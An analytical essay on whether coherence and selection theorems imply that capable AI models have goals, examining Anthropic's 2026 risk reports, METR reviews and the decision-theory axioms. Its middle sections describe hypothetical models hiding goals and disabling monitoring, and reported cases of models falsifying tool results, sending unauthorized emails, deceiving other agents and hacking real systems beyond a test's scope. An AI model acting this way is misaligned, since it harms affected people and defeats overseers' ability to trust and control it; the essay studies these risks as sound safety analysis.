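# Coherence and selection theorems as evidence about how goal-directed a trained AI model is

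## The question and the background it needs

Coherence theorems are mathematical results that connect consistency in an agent's preferences with maximizing expected utility. Selection theorems describe the internal structure a system will have if a process such as evolution or machine learning kept it because it performed well. AI safety researchers have used both to argue about how advanced AI systems will behave, often before anyone had built those systems.

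The best-known of these arguments is meant to show that a capable model has goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If it holds an apple, it will pay a little to swap it for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more to get an apple back. It then has the fruit it began with and less money. According to the argument, a highly capable system would avoid losses like this, so its preferences must be consistent. Consistent preferences amount to maximizing some utility function, and a system that does that has goals.

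Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, one of the primary texts of the argument, opens by asking what a newcomer would ask, which is why an AI would care about expected utility just because it is popular with academics. Its answer is that coherent decisions imply consistent utilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives a version of the argument that doesn't require the agent to reflect. Agents that pay for a series of trades that returns them to where they started end up poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that look like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way.

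Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from early 2026, argues that the model has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", roughly meaning goals that could lead it to catastrophic sabotage across its ordinary use. By August Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the inference from capability to goals is sound, a reviewer has a reason to distrust the report's claim before looking at any test of the model, and that reason gets stronger with each more capable release. The reviewer can disregard the inference if it is unsound. The theorems may also be true but concern something other than what the developer is claiming, and checking this requires knowing what the terms mean.

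### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference is a comparison between two options in which the agent would either take one over the other or be indifferent. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An ordinary action such as setting out for the station counts as a lottery, since the train may or may not run.

Take a traveller for whom the evening can end in three ways: home by six, home by eight, or a night on a station bench. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for the better-liked. Say 10, 6 and 0. A coach is certain to arrive at eight. A fast train would arrive at six, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the line fails and the traveller gets the bench. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

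- coach: 1 × 6 = 6
- train: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

An expected utility maximizer takes the train. If the chance of failure rises to 50 per cent, the train's expected utility drops to 5 and the same agent takes the coach.

The numbers are partly arbitrary. Doubling them all and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5, and the train still wins, now by 19 to 17. Only the position of the middle outcome between the other two matters. A 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 means that the traveller is indifferent between arriving at eight for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of six o'clock and a 40 per cent chance of the bench. So an observer could in principle work out the utilities by offering lotteries and watching the choices. Decision theory likewise starts with preferences and derives the numbers from them. In the classical theorem that Levine presents, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved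 that preferences obeying four axioms always admit a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does, and that this function is unique except for rescaling of the kind just shown. An agent can therefore choose *as if* it were calculating expected utilities without doing any calculation.

Decision theorists call preferences that satisfy such axioms coherent. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, uses the word for preferences that need only be complete (any two outcomes can be compared) and transitive (the comparisons never run in a circle). Those conditions are enough to rank outcomes but not enough for expected utility. Anthropic uses "coherent" for goals that a model pursues consistently from one interaction to the next. A model could consistently pursue sabotage and still fail the decision theorist's test because its preferences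 about something unrelated were circular.

### How a language model acquires whatever goals it has

A language model's behavior comes from training, not from a utility function that developers write into it. The model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, it receives stretches of text from a vast collection and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and more recently to solve mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning: the model makes an attempt, a reward function scores it, and the procedure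 adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what a system has observed into an action or into probabilities of actions. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next.

Developers choose the data and the reward, and some also train for a particular character, but they have much less control over which goals, if any, the finished model has. For now, they have to train the model before they can find this out. The reward is a score that shapes the weights during training, and the finished model need not seek it. Levine cites experiments on "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent competently pursues something other than its training reward once its surroundings change. He writes that a theory that could predict a model's effective utility function from its training would be an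 important advance.

According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but later training with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically makes it so. Whether that is right depends heavily on what "goal-directed" means, and writers use the term in at least three ways.

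### Three meanings of "goal-directed"

In the weakest, descriptive sense, a system is goal-directed if some utility function describes its behaviour. Every model is goal-directed in this sense, including harmless ones, because, as AI Impacts points out, an observer can always write down a function that ranks what the system actually did above every alternative. For example, a robot that lies on the floor twitching maximizes a function that ranks that exact sequence of twitches highest.

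The predictive sense is stricter, because it requires that we can predict what the system does from the hypothesis that it is pursuing some outcome. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) direct their main criticism at a definition of this kind by MacDermott and colleagues, who illustrate it with a mouse in a maze. The better we can predict the mouse's turns by assuming it is after the cheese, the more it is directed at the cheese. Random turns give the lowest score, and turns that are uniquely best for reaching the cheese give the highest. The twitching robot's utility function fails this test because an observer can write it only after the twitching is over.

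A prediction always covers some range of situations. A thermostat behaves as if it wants a warm room. Levine describes wiring its output to an air conditioner, so that the colder the room gets, the harder the thermostat works to cool it. The goal of a warm room predicts the thermostat's behaviour perfectly while the original wiring is in place, but predicts the opposite of what it does after the rewiring.

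Rajcic and Søgaard raise a stronger objection. When a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, all routes are equally good, so aimless wandering looks the same as searching. It is also unclear whether the mouse is after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property but only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system. A safety reviewer can accept part of this, because which description of the mouse is correct matters only where the descriptions predict different actions, and an experimenter can test those cases by moving the cheese. With an AI model, however, it may be impossible to safely stage the situations that would distinguish a harmless goal from a dangerous one.

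In the third sense, a system is goal-directed if something inside it represents an outcome and that representation drives its actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in a language model that had to steer through a grid, written out as text, to a goal square. They trained probes, which are classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to decode how the model represented its own position and the goal's. The probes recovered a coarse map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. This is evidence that the information is present. To show that it drives the moves, an experimenter would also have to alter it and see whether the moves change.

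A claim that a model has no dangerous goals is about the internal sense of having a goal. It means that nothing in the model would drive it towards a harmful outcome if the chance came. In the descriptive sense, the claim would be false of every model ever trained. The predictive sense is closer, because reviewers ultimately care about behaviour, including behaviour in situations that no test has covered. But a model that hides a goal may act under test just like a model that lacks it. Anthropic describes a coherently misaligned model as one that would also take opportunities to keep its goal from being discovered, and Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well whenever that served those goals. Behaviour under test is often the best available evidence about a model's internal goals, but it can mislead.

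### Safety cases and defeaters

AI developers have borrowed the safety case from engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power, who have long had to justify claims about systems they cannot test to destruction. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a safety case, also called an assurance case, as a "structured argument" that a system meets its safety goals when operating in its intended context. It consists of a top-level claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence bears on the claim.

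Suppose a town wants to open a footbridge. The claim is that the bridge can safely carry 200 people. The evidence is a load test in which contractors loaded the deck with sandbags weighing one and a half times as much as 200 people, and nothing bent. The argument is that a bridge that holds that much weight without damage will hold a lighter load.

A defeater is a reason to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an inspector's discovery of a crack through a main girder. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim as it seemed to, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. For example, an engineer could point out that sandbags lie still, whereas people walk, sometimes in step, and can set a deck swaying. The test would then have measured the wrong kind of load. Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals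 and Refutations*, relates both terms to similar ones in the study of argument. Several of the examples in *Defeater Cards* (2026) are undercutting defeaters, including unsupported steps of inference and evidence whose scope does not match the claim.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives two ways to resolve a defeater: refute it, or sustain it and change the argument or the system. The case is incomplete until the reviewers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

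The inference from capability to goals could enter a safety case as either a rebutting or an undercutting objection. The strong version would rebut the claim that a model has no goals, by arguing that capable models have goals and this model is capable. Showing that those goals are dangerous would take a further step. A milder version would undercut the evidence for the claim. Part of Anthropic's argument is that earlier, similar models showed no sign of coherent misaligned goals in wide use. AI Impacts holds that systems with preferences are under some pressure to become more coherent, and probably more goal-directed as a result, though the pressure is perhaps so weak that it often doesn't matter. If this pressure turned out to be strong, a weaker model's clean record would be poorer evidence about its successor. Anthropic restricts the argument to models close to their predecessors in training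 and capability, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

A theorem might also help the developer. If someone proved that only systems with coherent preferences can carry out a long deception, incoherence measured in a model would be evidence that the model can't carry one out.

### Three families of result

The mathematics behind all this comes in three families, which informal versions of the argument tend to run together.

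Representation theorems prove that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the agent can be described as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent whose preferences break an axiom would accept each trade in a series that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Selection theorems derive what structure a system will have if it was selected for performing well in some class of environments.

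In the inference from capability to goals, the money pump argument gives an agent a reason to obey the axioms, and the representation theorem shows that an agent that obeys them can be described by a utility function. Both start from an agent that already has preferences and end with a description of its choices. Selection theorems start from performance, which developers can measure. Some of them reach conclusions about what a system must encode, which is closer to the internal sense of a goal. However, the two that Levine sets out recover a system's model of its environment and take the system's aim as given.

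## What published safety arguments claim about a model's goals

Since 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports that include claims about its models' goals. A coherence or selection theorem matters for safety only if it supports or defeats claims like these, so their exact wording is important, and that wording has changed from one report to the next.

The series began with a pilot report on the language model Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic (2025) finalized in October. Two of its three main claims are about ability. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, and on complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when prompted to. The third is that the model was unlikely to have "dangerous goals or values that are stable across interactions". Anthropic added that the model might still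 take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts.

Anthropic was only "moderately confident" about Opus 4's goals, but it had concrete evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Opus 4 still made mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic, and it had tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. A model with these limits would struggle to carry out a long plot in secret, whatever its goals. Anthropic acknowledged that this was less reassuring about harm that takes only one action.

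This kind of reassurance does not last. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In its report on the model, the claim about goals comes first.

### What the February 2026 report tries to rule out

Anthropic describes two hypothetical models with dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that could consistently motivate potentially catastrophic sabotage across ordinary use. One model routinely checks whether a high-stakes interaction offers a chance to disable its monitoring. The other repeatedly misreports research results in small ways until the company trusts a safeguard that the model later exploits. Each model hides its goal and pursues it flexibly in situations that have little in common.

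Anthropic contrasts this with context-dependent misalignment, where a model has a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of interactions and does nothing elsewhere to further or hide it. For example, a model might plant flaws in software only when the customer is a certain bank, and in all other conversations have no goal of harming the bank or hiding the sabotage.

The distinction matters to Anthropic because it affects how far the other evidence can be trusted. If the model has no coherent misaligned goals, it is very unlikely to be systematically resisting study, so researchers can take most test results at face value. Context-dependent misalignment doesn't corrupt the tests in this way, but testers may never try the contexts that trigger it. Anthropic considers its case against this kind of misalignment somewhat weaker, and it assumes in the report that Opus 4.6 may have rare forms that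 nobody has found.

The inference from capability to goals casts doubt on only one of these two conclusions. If capable systems tend towards consistent preferences, that is a reason to worry that a model has coherent goals. But a model that wants something in one setting and is indifferent to it everywhere else looks more like a failure of coherence, and a theorem showing that models tend towards coherence would, if anything, be a reason to expect fewer such cases.

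Anthropic supports its conclusion about coherent goals with three claims:

- Any model that it trains by its current standard practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have such goals.
- Its alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios, outside testing and a look at the model's internals, found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from such an assessment.

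Anthropic regards no single claim as sufficient. They work together roughly as a prior probability, a test result and a statement of how sensitive the test is. Anthropic doesn't put numbers on them, but invented ones show the structure. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that training produces a model with dangerous goals, and that the assessment would expose such a model 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has dangerous goals is

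(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1 per cent.

If a theorem persuaded a reviewer to start at 50 per cent, the same clean result would leave about a 17 per cent chance that the model has dangerous goals. If the model were also good enough at hiding such goals that the assessment would expose them only 20 per cent of the time, the chance would be 44 per cent. A sound argument that capable models have dangerous goals would therefore weaken the safety argument even if nobody found fault with the tests. The first claim should be examined most closely because it is the one such an argument would undermine.

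### Why Anthropic expects its training not to produce dangerous goals

One of Anthropic's three kinds of evidence for the first claim is the clean record of earlier models in wide use. Anthropic acknowledges a gap in this evidence. A model could avoid doing anything suspicious for many months so as not to be caught, and its record would look the same as a harmless model's. Anthropic replies that models at or below the current frontier are very unlikely to arrive at this strategy without intermediate failures that would give some warning. This is plausible if capabilities rise in small steps, but less so if they jump.

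The argument from training incentives is the closest to selection theorems. Anthropic worries that very complex reinforcement learning environments (tasks together with their scoring) might directly reward power-seeking in the longer term. It says it avoids the extremely long or real-world-facing tasks that could plausibly do this, and that its environments are generally too narrow to give much direct incentive for such traits.

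Anthropic says it knows of no satisfactory, crisp definition of "narrow" that it could check its environments against. To quantify its researchers' intuition, it gave Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model under review, extensive information about how each environment worked, including the full training codebase. Opus 4.5 then scored each environment from 0 (a typical, well-scoped task) to 100 (highly concerning). The rubric covers broad world-optimization, where the task description or scoring encourages the model to pursue open-ended goals in the world beyond the immediate task. It also covers whether power, resources, influence or avoiding shutdown would help the model earn a high reward.

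No environment scored above 18, apart from a small minority where the grader failed to run. The highest scores went to mathematics problems that used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt includes a statement that exploiting flaws in the scoring is acceptable. This is meant to keep the model from learning to associate such exploits with being a bad actor in general.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the rubric, but the score of 18 is hard to interpret. A score of 80 would have been alarming, but the rubric describes only the two ends of the scale, and Anthropic doesn't report how Opus 4.5 scored an environment built to reward power-seeking. If such an environment got 25, then 18 would not be comforting. Opus 4.5 also came from much the same training process that it was grading.

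Another problem is that Opus 4.5 scored the environments one at a time, whereas training uses all of them on the same model. If collecting spare login credentials helped a little in each of a thousand tasks, every task would deserve a low score, but training would still reinforce the habit a thousand times. Anthropic did see Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring authentication tokens during internal use, though the report doesn't show that the behaviour arose this way.

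The training-incentives argument is an informal selection argument that infers what a trained model is probably like from what training rewards. Anthropic cites no selection theorem for it, and no coherence theorem anywhere in its case for the first two claims. A theorem of the usual form may not help. Selection theorems typically show that good performance requires some structure, whereas Anthropic needs something closer to the converse, that a model won't develop a dangerous goal if its environments don't require one. Environments may permit a goal without requiring it, and training can produce traits that nobody rewarded.

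Anthropic accepts this last point. The main way it could foresee dangerous goals emerging in the near future is indirectly, through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Its earlier research on "natural emergent misalignment" had found that models that learn to cheat in this way can go on to misbehave in other settings. Anthropic does not consider this a major risk in Opus 4.6, for practical reasons. It used inoculation prompting in the riskiest settings and new tools for spotting mismatches between prompts and rewards. It also observed that behaviour related to reward hacking was not significantly more common than in earlier models, despite much more reinforcement learning, except that the model was moderately more over-eager when operating a computer through its graphical interface.

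Anthropic also trained the model towards traits such as honesty and warmth, hoping that it would behave in new situations as a wise and morally serious person might. It cites the alignment assessment as its evidence that this largely worked. The first claim therefore depends partly on the second, and a reviewer who doubts the assessment should have less confidence in both claims.

The third kind of evidence is that Anthropic found it hard to produce coherently misaligned models even on purpose. The model from the emergent misalignment research sometimes behaved unacceptably, but inconsistently across settings, and Anthropic considers it better described as generally prone to misbehave than as having a goal. Other models that Anthropic trained to lie about certain kinds of information readily admitted lying when pressed. In a third project, researchers used heavy-handed methods to instil a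 coherent misaligned objective, then needed intensive further training to stop the model from confessing it.

This evidence bears directly on the coherence argument because an ideal maximizer would have an obvious reason to conceal a goal that its developers would remove. The model in the third project did not conceal its objective until researchers trained it to, so at that level of capability, a model could have a goal without protecting it. However, the researchers mostly used models ranging from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as "more capable and coherent" than those. Any pressure towards coherence would therefore weaken this as evidence about Opus 4.6, just as it weakens the earlier models' clean record.

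### Misbehaviour in pursuit of assigned tasks

Anthropic observed Opus 4.6 taking risky actions without asking permission and, in rare cases, sending unauthorized emails to complete a task. On difficult tasks, the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. When instructed to single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective in a test with several AI agents, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants.

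Anthropic believes the exceptions to good behaviour are mostly over-eagerness and the aggressive pursuit of goals that users had worded strongly. It says this pattern is "well explained by the simple goal of completing assigned tasks" and does not suggest a more specific dangerous goal that the model would work to hide. Anthropic also knew of no case in which the model appeared to try to hide its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning.

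So Anthropic does attribute a goal to the model, in the predictive sense of the word. The goal seems to operate across very different situations, so it is also fairly coherent in Anthropic's sense. Anthropic claims only that the best candidate for a stable goal is harmless, not that the model has no stable goals. A theorem showing that capable models have goals would not refute this claim, because a model whose goal is to do its assigned tasks would satisfy the theorem.

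"Completing assigned tasks" may not be the right description of the model's goal. It accounts well for the unauthorized emails but less well for the falsified tool results, because a model that invents the output of a broken tool has only made the task look complete. "Get a result that will pass inspection" fits both, and is what one would expect from training that rewards whatever the scoring procedure accepts. The two descriptions predict the same conduct wherever someone checks the work properly, but different conduct where nobody can, which is also where sabotage would be hardest to detect. The evidence in the report doesn't settle which description is correct, and perhaps neither fits every case.

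### How the August 2026 report recast the claims

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, still contrasted coherent misalignment with context-dependent misalignment (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reorganized the argument by its August *Risk Report* (2026), which concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. It published that report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

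The new report defines misalignment without mentioning goals, in a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Misalignment is "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the constitution that Anthropic has written for its models. The computation doesn't have to be observable, so a model that schemes within a single pass through its network and then gives an innocent answer counts as misaligned.

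Anthropic then classifies misalignment in several ways, which Mowshowitz paraphrases:

- It is *coherent* if it is directed at some goal or set of preferences that we disfavour.
- It is *pervasive* if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that one would expect it to appear during training or evaluation, and *context-dependent* if the conditions for it are narrow enough that testers could plausibly miss it.
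- It is *known* if there is reason to think that it probably exists.
- It is *severe* if it could contribute to one of the routes to catastrophe that the report analyses.

Coherence still has a definition, but the main claims no longer use it. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment, and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. For each part,

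risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

A theorem linking capability to goals would be relevant to the first factor of the second part. Anthropic uses four subclaims to support Claim 3, which is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It reuses most of the February evidence but now judges each piece separately.

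| Evidence | Place in the February argument | August claim about unknown pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Anthropic models | Claim 1 | 3.1: unlikely |
| Attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose | Claim 1 | 3.2: somewhat unlikely |
| The training of the models under review | Claim 1 | 3.3: somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Claim 2 | 3.4: unlikely |

Anthropic gives its two weaker verdicts to the evidence about training, which is where a selection theorem would be relevant, so its conclusion depends little on its informal selection argument. It bases none of the four verdicts on a general result about what capable systems must be like. Moving from several verdicts of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to an overall "very unlikely" requires them to be at least partly independent, but they share a weak point. Anthropic's separate Claim 1 is that its models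 are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without being noticed. If a model did have them, a clean history and a clean assessment would both be weak evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic notes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

The argument from earlier models relies on each model resembling the last, but Mowshowitz estimates that Mythos Preview is several release cycles' worth of progress beyond Opus 4.6.

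Replacing "coherent" with "pervasive" changes how much a theorem could settle. A model that misbehaves in most settings for no consistent reason would be pervasively but not coherently misaligned. In February, Anthropic counted the erratic behaviour of its emergent misalignment model as mildly reassuring because the model showed no coherent goal. Under the August definitions, the same behaviour could count as pervasive misalignment. Proving that capable models have coherent preferences would therefore address only some of the cases the August claim covers, and proving that they lack them would not establish the claim.

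Mowshowitz doubts that the split between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is a good one. The context that triggers the bad behaviour might be that the model is confident it isn't in training or under evaluation, or that it has enough leverage to gain a lot by acting. Such misalignment would be context-dependent by definition and perhaps more dangerous than the pervasive kind. The February definitions handled this case better. They counted a model that behaves well in tests to protect its goal as coherently misaligned, whatever its visible behaviour, because it is hiding the goal. Such a model is hard to place in the August classification. Its scheming may run through nearly every interaction, which suggests "pervasive", but testers could easily miss it, which suggests "context-dependent". A competent maximizer with a dangerous goal would behave this way, so the model that the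 coherence argument predicts could fall into the category where Anthropic's evidence is weaker.

### Why the rating rose from very low to low

According to the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a higher risk rating in August because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic did not say that it had found a dangerous goal. As Mowshowitz reads the August report, Anthropic thought the claims alone would justify a rating of "very low" and chose the higher one out of caution.

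The disclosures concerned tests in which models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, all in evaluations that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and identified the fourth in August. The fourth dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose goals Anthropic assessed in February. It doesn't refute the February conclusion, because a model that attacks what it has been told is a simulation need not have a dangerous goal. But the February case relied heavily on the absence of warning signs, and Anthropic found this serious incident only months later, when it went looking.

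The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on 4 August. It had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

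Anthropic's explanations of these events have not been entirely consistent. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents of this kind were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as "evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back the letter. Misconfiguration can't explain the British case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August 2026, blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

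As in February, Anthropic thinks that the models were trying to do their tasks, but it now treats what they were willing to do along the way as misalignment. A model can therefore have no dangerous goal, in the sense of wanting a harmful outcome, and still harm people who are in the way of a harmless one. Even if a safety case proved that a model has no dangerous goals, it would not cover one of the ways in which models have gone wrong.

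### What the outside reviewers concluded

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the pilot. It had access to an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the reasoning and considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments.

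METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR was less sure that the assessment would expose a problem, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some low-severity misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model, and it is weak evidence about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

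METR's review of the August report, published on 20 October, is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, in part because they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

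The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion without relying much on the claim about goals. This is reasonable for now, but it will become less reasonable as models become more capable.

### Whether other developers make similar claims

Other developers have published few comparable documents. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot exercise that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but that report is an outside assessment of the risk from AI agents inside those companies, not a developer's own argument that a particular model lacks dangerous goals. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that companies generally do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try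 to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

A model might have no dangerous goal when training ends but acquire one in use, for instance through a persistent memory or through text written by other copies of it. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, compares companies' risk reports and credits only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos with explicitly discussing this possibility. If misalignment can spread this way, a goal that starts in a few contexts could reach others, and an assessment of the model at the end of training would not cover the goals it acquired later.

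## Representation theorems and how little they rule out

Anthropic cites no coherence theorem in its safety arguments, so a critic who wants to use one against those arguments has to show what it implies about a particular model. The usual choice is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, published in the 1940s. Its proof is sound, but what it implies about an agent depends almost entirely on what the person applying it counts as an outcome.

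### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L. A mixture such as pL + (1 − p)N leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. The theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
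- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0.

Completeness and transitivity together turn the preferences into a ranking. Continuity excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than the rest. Someone who would like an extra pound but wouldn't accept any chance of death, however tiny, to get it breaks this axiom. Independence means that a component shared by two lotteries doesn't affect which one the agent prefers.

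Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome ω a number, such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

L(ω) is the probability of ω in lottery L, so each sum is an expected utility. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form au + b, with a > 0. This is the kind of rescaling that left the traveller's choice of train unchanged.

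Suppose someone could spend a week in the mountains (A), on the coast (B) or at home (C), and prefers them in that order. Because the zero and the unit are free, set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), offer a choice between the coast for certain and a gamble between the mountains and home. With a 50 per cent chance of the mountains she takes the coast, and with a 90 per cent chance she takes the gamble. The axioms guarantee a switching point somewhere in between. If she is indifferent at 70 per cent, then

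u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This one indifference predicts choices that nobody has offered her yet. Consider these two lotteries:

- 20 per cent mountains, 50 per cent coast, 30 per cent home: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55
- 80 per cent coast, 20 per cent home: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

She should narrowly prefer the lottery with no chance of the mountains. The same answer follows from the axioms without using utilities. By independence, she can replace every chance of the coast with the 70/30 gamble she likes equally well. The lotteries then become a 55 per cent and a 56 per cent chance of the mountains, with home otherwise, and she prefers the 56 per cent chance.

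With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but 100 numbers are enough to describe every choice. The theorem is essentially about when such a short description exists.

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people answer in a way no utility function can fit. They prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u(£1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(£5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. So the axioms exclude some preferences, as long as the outcomes are just sums of money.

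### Savage's theorem

The lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem have known probabilities, like bets at a roulette table, but in most decisions the probabilities are not known. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences between acts, where an act has a result for each way the world might turn out. From a longer list of axioms, Savage derived both a utility function and the probabilities that the agent acts on.

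Suppose an observer offers someone a choice between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if a wheel with 100 equal segments stops on one of the first n. If she switches from the rain bet to the wheel once n passes 30, the observer can tell, without asking what she believes, that she acts as if the chance of rain were 30 per cent.

This works only if £10 is worth the same to her whatever the weather, which Savage's axioms require. If £10 is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, because she will need a taxi, the same choices fit about an 18 per cent chance of rain. An observer who sees only the bets can't tell whether she expects rain or would find the money more useful if it rained.

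### What "as if" leaves open

Both theorems apply only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and they give no reason to think that any particular agent does. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply one.

Even when an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the utility function can't explain those preferences, because an observer derives it from them. For the same reason, "maximize expected utility" is empty as advice. Someone who satisfies the axioms already maximizes expected utility, and someone who violates them has no such function to maximize.

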